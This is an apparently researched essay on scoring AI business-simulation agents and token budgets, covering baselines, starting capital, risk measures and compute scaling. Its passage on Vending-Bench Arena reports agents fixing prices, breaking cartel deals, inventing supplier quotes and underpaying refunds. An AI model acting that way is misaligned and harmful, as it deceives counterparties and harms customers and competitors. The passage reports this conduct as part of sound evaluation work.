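Astra has the highest mean score, but Sol outscored the rule by more than Astra did when the rule took each agent's place. DeepSeek V4 Flash has a much lower mean score than the rule, yet it beat the rule when the two managed the same company. The order can change because each agent's zero point is now the rule's score in that agent's place, and the rule faces different competitors depending on which agent it replaces. When it replaces Astra, for example, it has to compete with Sol.

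The two measures also use different markets. The mean score averages 24 results per manager, including those from markets where the rule has replaced a rival. A model's own gain uses only its results from the three markets with all eight models. This difference, rather than the baseline, may explain some of the change in order.

Both leads are uncertain because scores varied widely between repeat runs. Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups three times with the same seed, and Sol averaged $87,210, $17,000 and $66,980. That spread is much larger than the $18,500 gap between Astra and Sol in the main ranking. But Astra came first all three times, and both models scored well above the rule each time.

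### Value created and value taken from rivals

Astra and Sol differ much more in what happened to the other companies. With Astra in charge instead of the rule, the eight companies together ended $466,680 better off, and about three-quarters of that went to Astra's rivals. With Sol in charge, Sol's company gained $131,550 but its rivals lost $221,220, so the eight companies together ended $89,660 worse off. Sol therefore did better than the rule for the owner of its company, but worse for someone with shares in all eight.

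Astra's effect on the market was positive under all three seeds. Sol's was negative under two and positive under one, so the evidence that Sol takes more than it creates is weaker. All three markets with Astra in them lost money overall, so Astra "created" value only in the sense that it made the total loss smaller.

The accounts show that rivals competing with Astra lost some revenue on average but cut their spending by more, while those competing with Sol lost more revenue than they saved. Astra's rivals seem to have gained largely by spending less. The scores leave out customers, who may have gained some of what the companies lost if competition from Sol pushed prices down.

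### An easier baseline

As a check, Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison under one seed, using a manager that takes no action as the baseline instead of the rule. This manager's company keeps its opening prices and never advertises, but it automatically reorders up to much larger stock levels than the rule does. In each seat it finished roughly $99,000 to $145,000 behind the rule, so every model looked better against this baseline.

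Three models showed a loss compared with the rule but a gain compared with no action, the easier baseline. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost its company $105,760 by the first comparison and gained it $38,880 by the second. Both figures are correct, but a developer could make a poor manager look useful by publishing only the second.

Changing the baseline could also reverse the measured effect on rivals. Under this seed, Astra's rivals were $170,340 better off than with the rule in Astra's seat, but $152,470 worse off than with the inactive manager there. A company that doesn't advertise is probably a weak competitor, so replacing it with almost any active manager could hurt the others. Astra's effect on the whole market stayed positive against both baselines, but Qwen 3.8 Max fell from second to sixth of the eight models on that measure. Yan and colleagues ran the inactive manager only once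 in each seat, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

### Rivals that adapt to the replacement

Researchers working on teams of learning agents faced this problem well before language models. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes crediting an agent with the difference between the group's result and the result with that agent's action fixed at a set value. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) uses a similar calculation, replacing one agent's action with a default action while the other agents' actions stay the same, and notes that choosing the default "can be problematic".

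*CEO Arena* keeps the same rivals, but they can react to what a new manager does. If the manager cuts prices, a rival may match them, reduce its advertising or build less capacity, and those decisions affect the other six companies in turn. The measured difference includes all of these reactions. We want to know this combined effect before letting an agent into a market, but it is a poor measure of the agent's own skill because the same decisions could earn more or less against different rivals.

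The reactions also vary a lot between runs. In three repetitions with the same seed, replacing the rule with Sol in the market changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by +$111,970, −$125,010 and −$207,290. Yan and colleagues examined all 56 effects of one model on another across five comparisons, and the average effect was larger than its standard deviation for only four of the 56. The totals for the whole market are more informative than any claim that one model helps or harms another.

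Adaptive rivals can also weaken the baseline. Yan and colleagues chose the baseline rule from 24 candidates by testing each against eight other rule-based companies. The chosen rule made an average of $79,500 in further tests against the same opponents, but it lost an average of $47,300 in the main markets, where its seven opponents were language models. A model that beats this rule has beaten a policy tuned for a different market, and a rule tuned against language models might have been harder to beat.

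## Adjusting for starting money

As shown earlier, subtracting the starting sum ranks the reseller and the factory buyer in the opposite order from dividing by it. The two calculations imply different amounts that each agent would have made with more money, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the market.

Five measures are common. A return is the gain divided by the starting sum, so turning $500 into $600 is a return of 20%.

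| Measure | Calculation | Fair when |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Final money − starting money | More starting money would not have raised the profit |
| Ratio | Final money ÷ starting money | Profit grows in proportion to starting money |
| Log growth | Natural logarithm of the ratio, often per day | The same holds, and the agent reinvests its earnings |
| Sharpe ratio | (Average return − safe return) ÷ standard deviation of returns | There are many returns, spread fairly evenly around their average |
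| Largest fall from a peak | (Peak − later low) ÷ peak | The question is how much of its money the agent put at risk |

### When opportunities don't grow with capital

The ratio of profit to starting money is a fair score for someone trading the shares of large companies, because with twice the money they can buy twice as many shares at nearly the same price and make twice the profit. In most small businesses, starting with twice the money doesn't double the profit.

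*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online stores. Its formula for customer demand limits how far a store can grow. In most store types, the raw demand for a category of goods, D, is multiplied by κ ÷ (κ + D), where κ is the category's capacity. If κ is 100 units a day, a raw demand of 100 produces 50 sales. An agent with ten times the money might stock enough products to raise raw demand to 1,000, but it would sell only 91 units. A second limit applies to the whole store. In one example, the two limits cut the demand for an accessory on a promotion day from 128 units to 9. An agent that starts with ¥1 million in this market will almost certainly have a lower ratio than an equally good agent that starts with ¥100,000.

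Minimum outlays cause the opposite error. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cross-border trading shop with minimum order quantities taken from real Alibaba.com listings. As with the factory buyer, a little more starting money could raise an agent's profit by a much larger proportion. The shop also pays a fixed daily overhead, which takes a larger share of a small starting sum. Agents lost money in 51% of the runs.

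Evaluators also disagree on what to count as an agent's final money. *Business Arena* includes unsold stock at a discount. *E-Commerce Bench* counts the bank account, the platform wallet and payments still in escrow, but no stock. An agent that spends ¥20,000 on goods on the last day therefore loses the full ¥20,000 in *E-Commerce Bench* but only part of it in *Business Arena*.

### Kelly's argument for logarithms

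The standard argument for log growth comes from John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet any share of their money on each one. Suppose each tip is right 60% of the time and a winning bet pays out double the stake. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected total, 6.2 times the starting money after ten bets. But the gambler then has a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times the starting money and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

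Kelly maximised the long-run rate of growth instead. A gambler who bets a share f of their money multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the average log growth per bet is

G = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

where p is the chance of winning. G is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is 20% here and gives growth of about 2% per bet. Over a long enough series, a gambler who follows this rule will almost certainly end up ahead of one who bets any other fixed share. If f is 1, a single loss leaves nothing, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so is G. This matches the gambler's situation, because someone with no money can't place another bet.

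The same property makes log growth awkward for scoring, because one bankrupt run gives an agent an average of minus infinity, however well it did in the others. Whether that is too harsh depends on who is funding the agent. A shopkeeper who entrusts all their savings to one agent has good reason to treat bankruptcy as a loss that success in other runs can't offset. A company that gives 100 agents $500 each loses only $500 when one fails, so it should care more about the average in dollars.

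Some evaluators might replace a bankrupt run's final balance of zero with a small sum to keep the average log growth finite, but the penalty for bankruptcy then depends on the sum they choose. For a run that starts with $1 million, a floor of $1 gives a log growth of −13.8, and a floor of $1,000 gives −6.9. It seems better to report the share of bankrupt runs separately, next to the growth of the runs that survived.

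Scoring an agent on log growth can also be unfair if it was told to finish with as much money as possible. The agent may reasonably take larger risks than Kelly's rule allows, and the evaluator would then be penalizing it for following its instructions.

### One CEO-Bench run scored four ways

CEO-Bench shows how far these measures can differ. The agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers through 34 tools, and can query the company's databases. Much of what it needs to know is hidden, such as what customers would pay. The score is the company's cash at the end, and the run stops if cash falls below zero. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and reported the final cash from each model's best run.

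Claude Fable 5 did best among the language models, with $12.63 million. The rule-based manager, which uses no language model, finished with $15.76 million, and Chen and colleagues put the ceiling at roughly $2.2 billion. The table shows five of the best runs on four scales.

| Manager | Final cash | Times the start | Share of the rule's gain | Way to the ceiling, in dollars | Way to the ceiling, on a log scale |
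|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 12.6 | 79% | 0.5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 11.3 | 70% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 2.4 | 9% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0.37 | −4% | −0.03% | −13% |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 0.03 | −7% | −0.04% | −44% |

The log-scale figure is ln(final ÷ start) ÷ ln(ceiling ÷ start). Fable multiplied its money by 12.6, while the ceiling is 2,200 times the starting money. Multiplying by 12.6 three times gives about 2,000, so on this scale Fable got about a third of the way to the ceiling. All four figures for Fable are correct, but someone could describe the same run as a triumph, a near miss, a total failure or a decent start, depending on which figure they chose.

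The dollar figure measures how much money the agent left unearned, which matters to an investor, but it is very sensitive to the ceiling. If the true ceiling were $220 million, Fable would have got 5% of the way there in dollars instead of 0.5%, while its position on the log scale would rise only from 33% to 47%.

That sensitivity matters because the ceiling is a loose estimate. Chen and colleagues added up the revenue from all 26 customer groups at the highest prices they would support, subtracted the costs, and multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost customers. The formula has no term for running out of cash. The assumed $40,000 a day of general product development would alone use up the $1 million by day 25, five days before the first subscription payments in the estimate arrive. The ceiling therefore looks more like what a company with plenty of capital could achieve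 than what an agent could achieve from this start.

Fable's 79% is also a comparison with a rule that had more attempts and better information than the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule on the same random seed they used for the agents, and reported the best. The rule bought advertising on the channel that the simulator's own table listed as most effective for its customers, while the agents had to work this out from sales data.

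Final cash also leaves out the state of the business. Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420, and Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers well before the end. Fable still had paying customers in the final week, so a buyer would presumably pay more for its company than one would expect from the $1.3 million difference in cash.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents about the new deadline. No model they tested finished above its starting cash. In Fable's best 500-day run, its cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 because it was spending on products and advertising that paid off later. Its log growth averaged 0.5% a day over the full run but −1.6% a day over those first 30 days, so a growth rate measured over one run length is a poor guide to the rate over another.

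The scaffold also affected the result. Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal one that clears the agent's history each week and keeps only its instructions and a memory file. Compared with their results in this scaffold, Fable did worse in Claude Code and Sol did worse in Codex, which their developers built for programming. Both agents took fewer steps per simulated day in the programming scaffolds.

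### What the best of three runs hides

One of Fable's three runs went bankrupt. The average survival time of 461.7 days implies that the bankrupt run lasted until about day 385. If we count its final cash as zero, Fable's average final cash is between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, depending on how the third run ended.

Sol's record is more lopsided. Its headline figure of $11.31 million comes from one run, and its other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190, so its average is $3.8 million and its median is zero. Qwen 3.7 Max never made a profit but never went bankrupt, so it would rank above Sol by median. The headline figure doesn't reflect Sol's bankruptcies, which would matter to someone choosing a manager for a single company.

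Scoring agents by their best run favours erratic ones, and the advantage grows with the number of runs. An agent that does brilliantly in a third of its runs and goes bankrupt in the rest has a 70% chance of at least one brilliant result in three runs and a 98% chance in ten. Comparing best runs is therefore fair only if every agent gets the same number of runs. Even then, the best run matters mainly to an operator who can discard failures, which the owner of a real company can't do.

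All the runs used one random seed, so a strategy that suited this market might not work in another. Results can also change between versions of a test. In the June 2026 abstract by Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the only models to finish above $1 million, but in the later results, GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,260. New runs or changes to the simulator could explain the difference.

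According to the June project page by Chen and colleagues, one of Fable's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two, some requests went to Opus 4.8 after a refusal. If requests were also redirected in the runs behind the later figures, another model did part of the work in the best run.

### Adjusting for risk

Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each and included bankrupt runs in the averages, which avoids the best-run problem. The team works at Alibaba, and the models it tested include Alibaba's own Qwen models. Five of the top results show how the ranking changes with the measure. Gain ÷ spread is a version of the Sharpe ratio that compares whole runs and sets the safe return to zero.

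| Model | Mean final assets | Times the start | Gain ÷ spread | Fall ÷ peak | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 28% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 14% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 59% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 24% | 0 of 5 |

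GPT-5.5 ranks third of the five by average, but last once we account for spread. If its two bankrupt runs ended with roughly nothing, its other three averaged about ¥1.17 million, well above Fable's average. If we ranked the agents by their best run, GPT-5.5 might place ahead of Fable.

The Sharpe ratio penalises unusually high returns. Suppose two agents each return 10% in four runs, but in the fifth the first returns 60% and the second 15%. The first agent never does worse, yet its ratio is 1.0 and the second agent's is 5.5. Five runs are too few to estimate the spread of returns well, so I would treat the ratios in the table as rough.

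The largest fall from a peak counts only losses. Sol had the biggest fall in yuan of any model, but it also had the most to lose. A ¥100,000 drop is a setback for a business worth ¥1 million but nearly ruins one worth ¥120,000. Fan and colleagues therefore divide the fall by the run's peak assets, which brings Sol's figure to 28%. Five models lost more than half of their peak assets on average, including all four that ever went bankrupt. This overlap is partly automatic, since a bankrupt run has lost most of what it had.

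Investors usually divide a fall by the peak before it, whereas Fan and colleagues divide it by the highest total of the whole run, which may come later. Fable's early fall in CEO-Bench was 37% of its starting cash but only 3% of its final cash. Dividing by a later peak makes early risks look small for any agent that survives them and then grows.

The main risks in *E-Commerce Bench* came early. An agent pays for stock immediately but must wait nine days after shipping for the payment to clear, then withdraw it. Two of GPT-5.5's runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had cleared. Three models that always kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh, while the two highest earners kept the smallest average cash buffers of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. This is Kelly's trade-off, in which holding back cash makes ruin less likely but slows growth.

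Agents were overdrawn for a total of 177 days. On 66 of those days, the platform wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, so an agent can go bankrupt in this test because it didn't transfer its own money out of the wallet.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the cost of doing nothing

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. Epoch AI describes the score as the agent's year-end money balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments.

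An agent that starts with $500 and does nothing runs out of cash after 250 days and goes bankrupt soon afterwards. The opening balance is therefore a poor zero point for scoring, since the agent must earn $730 before fees to end the year with the $500 it started with. The fee also distorts comparisons of the ratio of final to starting balance. After a year, an idle agent would have 27% of a $1,000 start left but 93% of a $10,000 start, even though it behaved the same way in both cases.

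Newer models don't always score higher. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, or 16 times its starting money, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500. Chen and colleagues report about $5,700 for Fable 5, a later model.

In this test, I think the gain is a better measure than the ratio. Opus 4.6's ratio of 16 is a poor guide to how it would do with more money, because one machine holds only so much stock and serves only so many passers-by. If Opus 4.6 had started with $1,000 and made the same profit, its ratio would have been about 8.5. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, which is a good day's profit multiplied by the number of trading days, without compounding. Opus 4.6 got about 12% of the way from $500 to that figure.

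The ratio also leaves out most of the capital. The agent has a machine and a place to put it, which a person starting out with $500 would lack. If the two are worth $4,500 and keep their value, Opus 4.6 turned $5,000 of capital into about $12,500, which is 2.5 times the starting amount rather than 16. The $2 fee may stand for rent, but that rent would be remarkably low. Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, also had its premises for free.

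### Price agreements in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In a 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year on a busy San Francisco street and wrote to each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

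The agents soon began to fix prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and could win it most of the customers.

Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all the runs, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes to bargain with suppliers, and it paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later moved towards similar deals.

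Earlier models behaved in related ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Fable was the only model to initiate collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and made less money. Its better conduct may have reduced its profit, though one model is weak evidence for that.

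A dollar earned through a cartel adds as much to the final balance as a dollar earned through good buying. Nobody in the simulation investigates or sues, so the agent in effect starts with a legal immunity that the real business it represents wouldn't have. An evaluator could build fines into the simulation, or at least publish the number of price agreements and unpaid refunds next to the balance.

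### Simulated profit and real bills

Fable's best CEO-Bench run cost $265.43 in charges from the model's provider. Subtracting this from the $11.63 million gain doesn't give the agent's profit, because the charges are in real dollars and the gain is in simulated dollars, whose scale the designers chose. Chen and colleagues could have divided the starting cash and every price by 100,000 without changing the problem. The same decisions would then have turned $10 into $126, and the agent would appear to have lost money after paying for its tokens.

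A real café's sales and token bill are both in real money, but a simulated shop's sales are not, so the evaluator can either report the two amounts separately or charge for tokens inside the simulated economy. Fan and colleagues charge nothing for tool calls and note that whoever deploys the agent pays for them. Vending-Bench 2 apparently does charge, since *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says the agent's instructions list a price of $100 per million output tokens. The same summary puts a run at 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 and bankrupt most agents, so one of these figures probably means something else. Charging for tokens makes the agent economise, but the designer sets the price, and the resulting profit is still simulated.

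### Varying the starting sum

An evaluator can directly test how an agent's result depends on its starting money by changing only that amount. For example, they could run Vending-Bench 2 from $500, $1,000 and $2,000 with the same model, scaffold and random seeds, then compare the average final balances. The invented figures below show three possible patterns.

| Pattern | From $500 | From $1,000 | From $2,000 | Suitable measure |
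|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit grows with capital | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Ratio or log growth |
| The market is small | $5,000 | $5,500 | $6,500 | Gain |
| There is a minimum outlay | $0 | $10,000 | $11,000 | Required budget, then gain |

Real results would probably mix these patterns, and then the whole curve is more useful than any one measure. Its slope also shows whether giving the agent more starting money is worthwhile. If an extra $500 at the start adds $2,000 to the final balance, it is a good investment, but if it adds only $500, the extra money went unused.

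Published tests that vary the starting sum are hard to find. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the competition, the length of the simulation and the scaffold, but they gave each model $1 million in the main test. Fan and colleagues started every run with ¥100,000. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since testing five starting sums with five runs each would cost about $6,600 at the price of Fable's best run, and far less with cheaper models.

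Such a test would measure how well the agent handles money as well as the size of the market. With a small starting sum, one bad order can end the run, so the result depends heavily on careful cash planning. An agent with a large sum can survive its early mistakes, so its result depends more on whether it finds enough good uses for the money. The GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt on day 17 might have done well with twice the cash. Evaluators should therefore report the bankruptcy rate at each starting sum as well as the average balance.

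Another useful test would multiply the starting cash, prices and fees by ten. This doesn't change the underlying business, so a sensible agent should end with ten times the money. If it behaves differently, it is reacting to the size of the numbers, which may also explain some of the apparent effect of starting money in the main test.

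## Adjusting for compute

Published tests that vary the token budget are much easier to find than tests that vary the starting sum. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate in cybersecurity tests. With that pattern, dividing the success rate by tokens would nearly always favour the smallest budget. For example, an agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 2 million does better with the larger budget, but its score per million tokens falls from 40 to 22.5. Evaluators therefore plot the success rate across the whole range of budgets instead.

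Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computing a model does while working on a task, as distinct from the computing used to train it.

### One long run or several short ones

An agent can use extra tokens in one long run or in several parallel runs. A long run lets it take more steps, check its work and fix mistakes, while parallel runs give it more chances to succeed, each from a fresh start. But if a task takes at least 4 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million tokens will all fail, while one run of 10 million might succeed. Parallel runs also need a person or an automatic check to pick out the run that worked.

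Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured when a long run stops being the better use of tokens. They chose 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics processors, where an agent can submit many solutions and each gets a score. A point is worth more on some problems than others, so they recorded only which of two results was better and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

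Independent attempts give a convenient reference. If one batch has n attempts and another has m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the first batch wins with probability n ÷ (n + m). In the Elo system, a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Setting the two equal gives

d = 400 log₁₀(n ÷ m)

The best of ten attempts therefore beats a single attempt 10 times in 11, which is a lead of 400 points. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400. An agent that gains more than 400 points from a tenfold longer run is building on its earlier work, while one that gains less would do better to start again.

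Liu and colleagues ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens, five times per problem. Several gained faster than the reference at first, but when the problems were pooled, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 rating points above one long session and 355 above ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. An evaluator who reports a budget of 100 million tokens should therefore also report how many sessions shared it.

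### Building a capability curve

To build a curve, the evaluator sets a token cap well above what the agent seems likely to need, runs each task several times, and logs the token count at which each run first succeeds. The curve at any budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget.

Suppose five runs have a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 1.5 million and 6 million tokens. One gives up at 3 million, and one is still working when it reaches the cap. The curve of success rate against budget is at 20% for 1 million tokens, 40% for 2 million and 60% for 10 million. The other two runs count as failures, but only the one that reached the cap might have succeeded with more tokens.

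Evaluations should therefore report how many runs a limit cut off alongside the score. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra never did, so a longer limit could have raised only GLM's score. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) counts unfinished answers separately from wrong ones for the same reason.

Evaluators usually plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis is a tenfold increase. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many tokens as the last, though it looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that many people misread these charts and got too excited about them.

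A chart of score against compute should show the tokens an agent was allowed, not the tokens it used. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ran every task at every budget and found that larger budgets raised scores. At any given budget, though, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, presumably because those tasks were harder. Plotting score against tokens used could therefore make extra compute look harmful.

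Reading the score at every budget off one set of long runs saves compute, but it assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. METR (2026) points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that agents may too. *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, notes that its curves show when the recorded runs succeeded, and that nobody told the agents to work within each plotted budget. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might skip a slow but thorough check, so a curve read from long runs may understate how well agents can do on small budgets.

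There is no standard rule for where a plateau begins. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) places it at the smallest budget where the model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays that high at every larger budget. On two sets of routine maths problems this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested, and on a harder set no budget qualified. The rule needs uncapped runs, which are often impractical for agents.

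### Where the gains stopped on seven benchmarks

The broadest published comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added existing results from two cybersecurity tests that covered a partly different set of models. All six models used one simple scaffold, which replaced older parts of a run's history with a summary so that the run could continue after its history exceeded what the model could read at once.

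Each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs, the agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run ended when it got one right. Agents could resubmit up to 999 times, but a run ended early if another model classified three answers in a row as essentially the same.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual published level. Where that level is a range, we use the top of it. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

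| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
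| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain was much smaller than FrontierMath's, but its cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget, and up to that cap its curve rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, since it comes from 12 tasks and varied a lot between models.

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling before the cap. By this rule, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of short hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between the usual budget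 and the cap.

These labels can depend on very few runs. Most of the benchmarks had about 100 tasks, so each model's curve in one feedback condition is based on about 500 runs. With that many runs, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for the rule to label the curve as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success is enough. McFadyen and colleagues present the rule as a descriptive convention, and it seems too sensitive to be used for much more than description.

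HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget didn't help. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Without feedback, every run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, so no run came close to testing what a model could do with 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the automated grader may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or the scaffold may not have suited the task. In a later account of the same results, AISI stresses that an agent giving medical advice can't check its own work the way a coding agent can by running code.

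Parallel runs did help on HealthBench, where splitting the 10 million tokens among ten runs and keeping the best answer raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Success meant scoring above the median. So the models could produce better answers, but a user would benefit only if someone could tell which answer was best. The main curves have the same weakness, because they credit each HealthBench run with its highest-scoring answer even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, HealthBench's success rate dropped more than any other benchmark's.

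Ten parallel runs also beat one long run on Humanity's Last Exam, by 61% to 42%. On the other three benchmarks the advantage was 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the cap. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

Feedback on correctness also changed the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Part of the larger gain may come from guessing repeatedly until an answer is marked right. Because the two conditions give different curves for the same model, an evaluator should use the condition that matches real use. A programmer's agent can run the tests after each attempt, but someone asking an expert-level question usually has no answer key.

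### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Like METR, AISI measures time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports its February estimate that the frontier's horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep new models comparable with old ones, and acknowledged that this understates what the newer models can do.

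AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) shows that raising the cap to 50 million tokens moved the frontier's 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap, so a horizon that appeared to double every four months at the lower cap would double every two and a half months at the higher one.

The explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took the cheapest successful run by any agent on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

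tokens needed = c × (human hours)^b

where c is the number of tokens for a one-hour task and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens, the formula gives these minimums.

| Human time | Tokens if b = 0.7 | Tokens if b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 4 hours | 2.6 million | 4 million |
| 10 hours | 5 million | 10 million |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million |

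An agent capped at 2.5 million tokens has plenty for the one-hour task but can't finish the four-hour one, however skilled it is. The evaluator would record a failure on every task of four hours or more and might conclude that the agent can't do long tasks.

By the same formula, a budget 20 times larger should be enough for tasks 20 times longer if b is 1.0, or about 70 times longer if b is 0.7. AISI's horizon grew only sevenfold, so agents presumably fail on long tasks partly for reasons that more tokens don't fix. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports similar evidence from a set of maths and programming puzzles. For most models, the tokens needed per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time, but the chance of success fell exponentially with that time, so reliability limited the models on hard puzzles more than token use per success did.

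The exponent b is uncertain. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that hour-long tasks take an agent millions of tokens and week-long tasks take billions, which is a steeper increase than its estimate of b implies. If b is at most 1.0, a 40-hour week of work should take no more than 40 times as many tokens as an hour of work, which is tens or hundreds of millions. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend.

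The 14-hour figure is rough as well. In May the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, it extrapolated the horizon beyond its data. AISI had also said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. In July it used a fitting method that can still give an estimate in such cases, but the estimate then depends partly on the method's assumptions. There is much stronger evidence that the low cap hid a large part of what the models could do than there is for the exact size of the gap.

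The extra tokens shouldn't be counted as waste. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more tokens on the same task from using more tokens because the task is bigger. A ten-hour job also costs more than a one-hour job when a person does it, so an agent whose cost grows in proportion to the human's is no less efficient on the longer job. One fairer arrangement might be a token cap that rises with the task's length.

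### When the ranking depends on the budget

Changing the token cap can change which agent ranks first, because some agents gain more from extra tokens than others. Suppose agent A succeeds on 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase, while agent B succeeds on 25% and gains 20 points. The two tie at 10 million tokens, and B leads above that.

| Token budget | Agent A | Agent B |
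|---|---|---|
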